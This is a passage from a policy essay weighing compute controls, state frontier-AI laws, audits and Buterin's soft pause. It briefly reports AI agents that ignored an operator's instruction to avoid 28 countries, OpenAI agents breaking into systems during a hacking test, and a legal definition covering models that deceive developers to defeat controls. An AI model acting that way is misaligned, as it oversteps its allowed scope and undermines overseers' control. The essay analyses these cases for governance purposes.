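Installing fixes appears to be the slower part in practice. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* relays industry figures that put the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018 and less than seven in 2025. Meanwhile, the median time organisations took to finish installing a fix rose from 32 days to 43. The two sets of figures come from different measurements, but a typical organisation seems to remain exposed for weeks after attacks begin.

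Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw, and AI makes it easier to compare the old and new versions of a program. Sometimes they don't need the fix. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, well before a fix was public.

Attackers appear to have gained ground in 2026, though not overwhelmingly. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's researchers recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 10.6 to 17.6. About three of the additional seven a month were flaws that attackers used before a fix existed, and the other four were already known. Attackers exploited only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so defenders who can tell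 which ones matter do not have to repair everything at once. The figures count flaws, not victims, so they are weak evidence of the total damage.

The operator of one campaign comes close to the small malicious actor of the original argument. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) relays an investigation by the security company GreyNoise into a single operator who directed a few hundred AI agents against print-management software at the end of August. The agents wrote attacks on two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into their first victim in under four hours. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The operator used a cheap open-weight model, and the agents did not follow an instruction to avoid 28 countries.

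This case is awkward for Buterin's proposal about hijacked equipment. If the same agents had used those computers to cause a catastrophe, many of the liable owners would have been schools that had not installed a fix released four days earlier. Few schools could pay much, and suing them would not give them better technicians. It might be better to hold the software's maker liable. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that such victims will become more common, because cheap agents make it worthwhile to attack obscure systems that human criminals used to ignore.

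Evidence from controlled contests is more favourable to defenders. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests between AI agents in which defenders repaired 54 percent of the flaws and attackers gained entry through 28 percent. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the defenders also had to keep their systems running and prevent every intrusion. The paper interprets this as a balance between the two sides, but 23 contests are too few to establish one. The contests also gave every defender a capable AI, which most schools do not have.

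Better-equipped defenders could therefore keep up, but in practice many have not. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend paying experts to test schools, hospitals and power grids with AI and to report what they find. This requires public money but no new power over anyone's computing.

### Slower defences against disease

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

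An attacker who has a pathogen's design still has to make it. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene at this stage by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. A company that makes DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. But an attacker could use a company that doesn't screen, or split an order among several so that none of them sees the whole sequence. The list might also miss a new sequence designed by an AI. Screening therefore works best if every supplier has to do it and they can compare orders, but that would also create a gatekeeper, for DNA rather than compute.

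If prevention fails, early detection can still save many lives. Suppose that cases double every three days. Finding the outbreak two weeks earlier means facing

2^(14 ÷ 3) ≈ 25

times fewer cases. Testing sewage for viruses is one way to gain those weeks. Detection has to lead to action, however, and a vaccine comes much later.

Buterin hopes to fill that gap with measures that work against any airborne disease. In a scenario he sets in 2042, most buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect a new virus, and an epidemic dies out after 60 percent of people follow simple advice about masks and staying home. The arithmetic is plausible. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, clean air that prevents half of those infections and precautions that prevent 40 percent of the remainder leave

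3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

new infections per case, and the outbreak shrinks. A more contagious virus would need stronger measures. The scenario also assumes that people have already fitted filters in a very large number of buildings, which would take many years. None of these defences threatens anyone's liberty much, but an attack could come before they are ready.

### Several authorities instead of one

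Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend polycentric governance, meaning several regulators, ideally in competition, instead of a single one. The idea owes much to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She studied communities that had managed pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without a central government or a private owner in control. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared pasture than they could feed through the winter.

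Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements shared several features. Everyone knew who was entitled to use the resource, and the users helped to make the rules. Monitors answered to the users, penalties began small and rose with repeated offences, and disputes were cheap to settle. Outside governments let the community organise itself, and larger systems were made up of smaller ones.

Compute meets some of these conditions. Officials can count large clusters, a few companies own most of them, and the frontier developers are few enough to watch one another. The crucial difference is that overgrazing harms the people who graze, so they have a reason to enforce the limit, whereas a dangerous model might kill strangers while its developer profits. A small first penalty is also reasonable for slightly exceeding a grazing limit, but not for an offence that could cause a pandemic.

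Overlapping regulators can still be useful. For example, three authorities might judge the same model independently, with any one of them able to block it. If each has a 20 percent chance of missing a serious danger, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 percent. However, they would also block more safe models. If each wrongly blocks 5 percent of them, together they block about 14 percent. And if each authority covers only its own country, the protection disappears, because a reckless developer can move to the most lenient country.

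Polycentric governance is a realistic alternative to a single authority for large commercial developers, because a company that wants customers in both California and Europe has to satisfy regulators in both places. It is a poor alternative for hidden groups that want only to cause harm, because they need no customers and can avoid every regulator except the one where they work.

### Where the fifth premise holds

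The fifth premise requires both that courts and defences sometimes fail and that control of compute would prevent what they miss. For most cyberattacks, compute control probably would not do this. The operator who attacked the schools used a model that somebody else had trained, and a few hundred agents running a cheap model may need little hardware. Better defences would have helped more, and most such attacks fall far short of mass harm.

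The premise is much stronger for engineered pandemics. Liability does not deter the attacker, vaccines arrive too late and the other defences are unfinished. Some binding control is justified at least until that changes, but controlling the DNA supply is more direct than controlling compute. Controlling compute adds most if AI makes it possible to evade DNA screening, or creates other threats with no comparable bottleneck.

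Liability and insurance can deal with accidents at large developers when the company is able to pay for the losses. For larger losses, they depend on near misses that may never happen, so there is a good case for inspecting the few companies that could cause such losses.

Armed forces are the hardest case, because liability does not reach them and governments may exempt them from compute rules as well.

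## Middle-ground proposals and how well they reconcile the two sides

Inspecting the few companies that could cause a catastrophe by accident is already a compromise between full central oversight and none. Several other proposals also try to give each side what it most wants. Four tests help to compare them:

- Does the proposal stop a malicious small actor?
- Does it limit the overseer, meaning what officials can learn, what they can forbid and whom they can favour?
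- Does it leave ordinary computer users alone?
- Can a later government withdraw it without leaving a dangerous power behind?

Supporters of central oversight worry most about malicious actors, decentralists about the overseer's power, and libertarians about the effects on ordinary users. All three have reason to want a proposal to be reversible if it turns out badly. Doing nothing would satisfy all of these concerns except the one about malicious actors, so a proposal that doesn't address malicious actors needs some other benefit, such as preventing accidents at large developers, to improve on doing nothing.

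### High thresholds with small developers exempt

The simplest compromise places legal duties only on developers of very large models. Illinois joined California and New York in taking this approach when its governor signed a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that all three states set the threshold at 10^26 training operations and reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

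Someone with $10 million can afford only about a twentieth of a training run at that threshold, so the threshold exempts small malicious actors by design. Lowering it enough to cover them would also cover many universities and start-ups, and would still miss anyone who downloads a model.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company that raises $5 billion from investors and trains a frontier model before it has any sales doesn't meet the revenue condition for a "large" developer. It must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, but it doesn't need a safety framework or an audit. This spares new competitors some of the costs that worry critics of regulatory capture, but it leaves a gap, because a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is.

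The law also does not cover governments. It applies only to private individuals and nongovernmental organisations, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The law therefore does nothing to address Buterin's fear of military AI.

The approach does better on the other tests, because officials cannot refuse a training run and ordinary users have no duties. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This is closer to registering a car than to applying for a licence, because officials do not have to approve the model.

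The revenue condition also stays useful for longer than a compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.4 a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $190 million to rent today would cost $19 million in about seven years. Many more developers would cross the compute threshold, but those with modest revenue would still be exempt from the heavier duties. A legislature can also raise the threshold or repeal the law without leaving special hardware in anyone's machines.

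### Auditors in place of a licensing agency

A licensing agency has to judge a model before its developer may proceed. Independent experts could instead examine the developer and publish their findings, which would give outsiders reliable information without giving anyone a veto. Illinois is the first state to require this.

From January 2028, each large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require that they be read on its premises and not copied. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. According to Levi and colleagues, a developer that fails to arrange the audit faces a penalty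 of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6 percent of that revenue.

The audit mainly tests whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The law lists subjects that the framework must cover, including the theft of unreleased models and the risk that a model will get around its developer's controls during internal use. But the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had complied with a weak framework.

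Another limit is that Illinois's law may not require developers to report incidents like the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report within 72 hours. Three of them require an injury, a death or harm from a catastrophic risk, and no one is known to have been hurt in the break-ins. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to defeat its controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether an escape during a hacking test qualifies. The law does cover what happens before a model's release, however, because large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use, normally every three months.

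### Who pays the auditor

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. The payment cannot depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, and the audit provisions don't limit how many years the same firm may serve.

Choice can undo much of the benefit of having several auditors. As with overlapping regulators, three independent auditors who each miss a serious fault 20 percent of the time would let it past only 0.8 percent of the time if all three had to approve. If the developer can instead learn their views in advance and hire the most lenient, the fault escapes whenever at least one of them misses it:

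1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49 percent

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes several safeguards against this. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable opinion, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry. A non-profit body modelled on the board that supervises American accounting firms would act as an "auditor of auditors", with government approval of its standards and power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would bring back a central authority, but its role would be limited to judging auditors' competence, with no say over particular models.

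Audits are also currently better suited to finding carelessness than fraud, because auditors lack the tools to catch a company determined to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. They recommend the second, which gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on what the company tells them, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

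### California's two laws about auditors

California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September 2026, including SB 813. By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organisations", and procedures for suspending them, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). No developer has to hire one of these organisations, or undergo an audit, as a condition of building or deploying AI. The law is more modest than suggested by *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, in which the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the main champion of both laws in the state senate, describes SB 813 as a "first-in-the-nation framework for independent, third-party assessments" of AI risks.

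SB 813 gives developers one indirect reason to hire an auditor. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence, so a company might pay for one to show a court that it had been careful. This makes the law more a supplement to liability than a substitute for a licensing agency.

The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register by January 2029, and from then on nobody may offer or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The signed version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they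 are working on the audit, a much weaker rule than the waiting period Brundage and colleagues recommend.

Levi and colleagues describe Illinois as the only one of the three states that requires frontier developers to have an audit. California will therefore restrict who may audit AI companies without requiring its largest developers to have an audit. A libertarian could object that the state, having declined to license developers, would be licensing the people who scrutinise them. Whether the register of auditors works as a licensing scheme will depend on how easily qualified newcomers can join it.

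The state laws are also more alike than one might expect from their number. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows the Californian and New York definitions and thresholds, and that it overrides local AI regulation within the state. Any mistake in the common template will therefore appear in all three states' laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a national standard. This doesn't prove regulatory capture, since a company may simply prefer one set of rules to fifty, but it does suggest that OpenAI expects to be comfortable under these rules.

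### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

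- Controls inside the company monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that somebody fixes the problems.

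The accord addresses the July break-ins more directly than the Illinois reporting rule because it expressly covers models that gain access to other systems in unintended ways. It also applies during training, before a model is released to the public. But its commitments are general. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices.

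Libertarians have little reason to object to the accord, since it is voluntary. But it has the largest companies write their own safety standards with the president's approval, which looks to decentralists rather like the alliance they fear. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. If Congress did so, the companies that wrote the standards would have a head start in meeting them.

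The accord is also too easy to withdraw from. A company under competitive pressure could stop honouring a voluntary commitment just when it mattered most, whereas a law binds companies until the legislature repeals it. The accord couldn't replace the Illinois audit either, because Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it requires an independent audit at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

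Either kind of auditing helps against malicious small actors only indirectly, because it can lead developers to protect their models better against theft. It does not cover an attacker who uses a downloaded open-weight model.

### Public computers for people who cannot afford their own

Governments can also respond to concentrated ownership by providing computing power themselves. The main American example is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free access to computers, data and models. GovExec (2026) reports that it began as a two-year pilot in January 2024 and that the National Science Foundation (NSF) is now making it permanent. According to NSF, 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners supported the pilot, and a new operations centre will run the common portal and train users. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026) announced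 in September that it will lead the operations centre jointly with a centre at the University of Texas.

UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a guide for scientists at the University of California, Riverside, recommends the pilot for training jobs that need hundreds of H100s or similar chips. Suppose that a university obtained 300 H100s for 30 days and they achieved 40 percent of their peak:

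300 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

A compute allocation about the size of GPT-3's training run would cost nearly $600,000 to rent and would transform what most university departments can do. The same chips would take 26 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so this allocation would not let universities compete at the frontier.

California's SB 53 provides for a state-run public computing cluster, called CalCompute, and gives a consortium until 1 January 2027 to report on how to build it. CalCompute can't provide evidence of how well public compute works until the state builds it.

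Public compute widens access without weakening oversight of the largest runs, so it is compatible with almost any other proposal. It could also address part of the libertarian complaint, because free computing time would be a natural way to provide Nozick's compensation to small laboratories burdened by a low threshold. Auditors and academics could also use it to check developers' claims, which is hard to do if only the developers can afford the experiments.

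Public programmes that provide free compute do not limit the overseer's power, though. Officials decide whose research deserves the chips, and a researcher who depends on an allocation may hesitate to criticise the government. The NAIRR pilot also relies on companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it offers some of its support as credit for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It therefore spreads the use of compute more than its ownership. A government can easily close such a programme, but users would then lose their access, perhaps halfway through a project.

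Public compute also does not stop malicious actors. Application reviews make public compute a poor place to train a dangerous model openly, but an attacker can rent chips elsewhere.

### Proving one fact about a training run

Reporting and inspection expose a developer's secrets to officials, and to any spy who gains access to the officials' files. Privacy-preserving verification is meant to avoid this by having a chip or data centre prove a single fact about a training run, such as that it used less than 10^25 FLOP, and reveal nothing else.

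An inspector can check that a training run took place as declared, without seeing the model's parameters or the training text, if the run is recorded as it happens. At regular intervals, the training software saves a copy of the model and publishes a short fingerprint calculated from it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the parameters, but it would no longer match if the developer later substituted a different copy. The inspector then picks some of the intervals at random. Inside the data centre, a machine that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals and reports only whether the results match the saved copies.

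If the developer falsified a fraction f of the intervals and the inspector checks m of them, the chance of catching at least one false interval is about

1 − (1 − f)^m

Suppose the run has 10,000 intervals. If the developer falsified a tenth of them, 30 checks would catch it 96 percent of the time and repeat only 0.3 percent of the training. If it falsified just 1 percent, 30 checks would catch it only 26 percent of the time, and the inspector would need about 300 checks to reach 95 percent. That would repeat about 3 percent of the training, still a modest amount of extra computing for a frontier developer. However, chips may round numbers in a slightly different order each time, so an honest repetition may not match exactly. The inspector has to allow small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to hide something within them.

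Zero-knowledge proofs can establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it, but applying current methods to an entire frontier training run would take far more computing than the training itself.

Undeclared training runs are the larger problem. A developer might prove all its claims about one run while conducting another in a different building. To rule this out, an inspector has to know where all the developer's chips are and what each has been doing, which again requires the register and the tamper-proof meter.

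According to Ansari, privacy-preserving verification and cryptographic proof of training were among the mechanisms that did not yet exist "at governance grade" as of April 2026, and the tools a treaty would need most are generally the least developed. Ansari thinks it would be enough for these tools to show evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, even if they could be defeated.

Cruder methods are available now, such as an electricity meter outside a data centre, which reveals nothing about the text or the model inside. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw up to 70 megawatts, so a meter can show that a building is capable of a very large training run. But it cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published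 how often such a method would raise a false alarm. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI could summarise records too sensitive for a developer to hand over, although auditors would then need a reason to trust the summary.

Of the proposals in this section, privacy-preserving verification would best address the fear of surveillance, if it worked. It limits what the overseer learns, but the overseer could still expand what developers must prove. A government could require proof that a training run was small, and later require proof that a chatbot had learned nothing from a banned newspaper. The system would also fail to constrain malicious small actors unless the rules covered their chips. If chipmakers built the system into hardware, repealing the law would not remove it from chips already in use.

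### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a decentralist, suggested an unusual compromise in January 2025. He considered what regulation he would support if AI turned out to be very dangerous and superintelligence were perhaps five years away. He preferred liability. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He thinks people can achieve as much in a year of wartime effort as in a century of complacency.

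The more advanced version of the scheme works through the chips themselves:

1. Manufacturers build a small trusted component into every industrial AI chip. Consumer hardware does not have one.
2. Each week, three major international bodies publish a digital signature. At least one of them has no connection to any military.
3. A chip keeps running only if it receives all three signatures.
4. The signatures do not name a device, so the same three work for every chip in the world.

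The last feature makes the decision all or nothing. An authority that renews each chip's licence separately can cut off a newspaper or an opposition party, but Buterin's three bodies could do so only by stopping everyone, including themselves. For the same reason, they could not quietly exempt an army from a shutdown.

As an optional safeguard, Buterin suggests that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that anyone can read. A government that obtained all three signing keys could then not secretly sign for its own chips after announcing a pause, because it would have to publish the signatures, and everyone else could use them too.

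He gives several other reasons for the design. The ability to pause places little burden on developers until somebody uses it. Inspectors could check chips at random. Going online for a signature every week is tolerable for a data centre but annoying for someone with a laptop, so the public would resist extending the scheme to home computers. He also expects any future method of building AI to depend heavily on compute, at least at first, so the control should still work after changes in technology that make other rules obsolete.

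### How often the chips would stop by mistake

A missing signature could also result from a technical failure or a political quarrel. Suppose that each body wrongly withholds its signature with a probability of 0.1 percent in any week, independently of the others. A year contains 3 × 52 = 156 signatures, so the chance of at least one false stop is

1 − 0.999^156 ≈ 14 percent

or about one year in seven. If the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in December 2025 all stopped for a week, the lost computing would be worth about $7 billion at October's rent for an H100. That excludes the harm to hospitals and businesses that depended on it.

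A rule that required only two of the three signatures would nearly eliminate this problem. Two bodies would have to fail in the same week, which has a probability of about

3 × 0.001^2 = 0.000003

Over 52 weeks this comes to about 0.016 percent, or one false stop in roughly 6,400 years.

The price is a weaker brake. Suppose that a real emergency arrives and each body has a 20 percent chance of wrongly continuing to sign, perhaps because a powerful member state insists on it. When chips need all three signatures, they keep running only if all three bodies make this mistake, which happens 0.8 percent of the time. When chips need only two, they keep running if any two bodies make it:

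3 × 0.2^2 × 0.8 + 0.2^3 ≈ 10 percent

The choice therefore depends on whether a needless stop or a missed emergency is worse. A grace period would help with technical failures. If a chip could run for four weeks on one set of signatures, a week's delay at one office would not stop it, but a real pause might take a month to begin.

These calculations cover only accidental failures. Under the three-signature rule, any one body could also deliberately stop the world's data centres by refusing to sign, and demand something in return for signing again. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one actor can go ahead without the others' agreement.

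### What a cut of 99 percent would leave

Cutting 15.7 million H100-equivalents by 99 percent would leave 157,000, about half the capacity of the largest single site at that time. If somebody could combine them all and run them at 40 percent of their peak performance, they would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 18 days. A run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly the frontier at the end of 2026, would take about a year. But the remaining chips would be scattered among homes, offices and old servers, so nobody could use them that efficiently. A 90 percent cut would leave 1.57 million, nearly as many as OpenAI alone was using.

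The bigger difficulty is reaching a 90 percent cut at all, because the chips already in use don't contain Buterin's component and would keep running without the signatures. Controlled chips would have to provide nine times as much computing as uncontrolled ones for a 90 percent cut, and 99 times as much for a 99 percent cut. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year, every new chip had the component and every old one stayed in use, reaching these levels would take 3.3 and 6.6 years from the first controlled chip. Retiring old chips would shorten the wait. But development would first take 18 months to four years, according to an estimate Ansari cites for comparable mechanisms, so the scheme could hardly be ready for a danger five years away unless work began almost immediately.

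Better training methods would also erode a pause. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, two years of progress would almost cancel a 90 percent cut in compute. Progress would continue during a pause, though probably more slowly, since researchers need chips for their experiments.

Buterin acknowledges that both liability and the pause have gaps and are temporary. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. The pause is meant to give people time to build defences, and it achieves little if they don't.

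### Objections to the soft pause from both sides

A supporter of central oversight would object mainly that the scheme does not single out malicious actors. A pause would stop a cancer laboratory's research and a bank's fraud detection, while somebody with a downloaded model and a few gaming graphics cards could carry on. It might also help an attacker, because the companies that repair software and the scientists who design vaccines would lose most of their compute. Buterin could reply that he designed the pause for a different danger, a superintelligent AI that escapes human control. Such an AI would need a lot of hardware, and reducing everyone's compute might well decide whether people could stop it. He would rely on defences and liability to deal with an attack by a small group.

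The proposal would also be hard to enforce on armies. The all-or-nothing rule prevents the three bodies from exempting them, but a country with its own chip factories could make chips for its army without the component. Random inspections would have to include military bases to discover this, and few armies would allow that.

Libertarians will object that the scheme reverses the normal presumption that people may use a machine until the state shows a reason to stop them. Under the scheme, the machine stops unless three distant bodies agree that it may continue. The owner has done nothing wrong and cannot argue an individual case, because the decision is not about any individual. Exempting consumer hardware protects most people's property, but not that of a small company that owns one server with eight industrial chips. Cloud customers would also lose much of what they use, even if their own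 laptops kept working.

A decentralist may be more sympathetic, since the scheme prevents favouritism better than any licence. But much still depends on who holds the keys. Buterin requires only that at least one body be independent of any military, so the other two could have military connections. All three might also depend on the same few governments for funding.

The bodies can end a pause by signing again. Abolishing the scheme is harder, because the components would remain in millions of chips and would stop them for good if the bodies closed or lost their keys. Engineers could let the bodies publish valid signatures for every future week at once, which would release all the chips permanently. But anyone who stole the keys could then do the same, and a single publication could permanently end the bodies' ability to pause the chips.

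### The four tests applied

The verdict on privacy-preserving verification depends on someone making it work, and the verdict on the soft pause depends on most chips containing the component.

| Proposal | Stops a malicious small actor? | Limits the overseer? | Leaves ordinary users alone? | Can be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High thresholds, small developers exempt | No, such an actor is exempt | Yes, officials cannot refuse a run | Yes | Yes, by repeal |
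| Auditor laws in Illinois and California | Only indirectly, if audits make models harder to steal | Yes, but auditors depend on developers for their fees | Yes | Yes, by repeal |
| White House accord | Only indirectly, in the same way | Yes, it gives officials no power to enforce it | Yes | Too easily, since a company can stop complying |
| Public compute | No | No, officials choose who gets the chips | Yes | Yes, but researchers lose access |
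| Privacy-preserving verification | Only if other rules cover the actor's chips | Partly: it limits what officials learn but not what they demand | Yes, if confined to data-centre chips | Partly, since built-in hardware remains |
| Soft pause | No | Mostly: it prevents favouritism, but one body can stop everyone | Until a pause begins | A pause can; the mechanism only if its designers provide a release |
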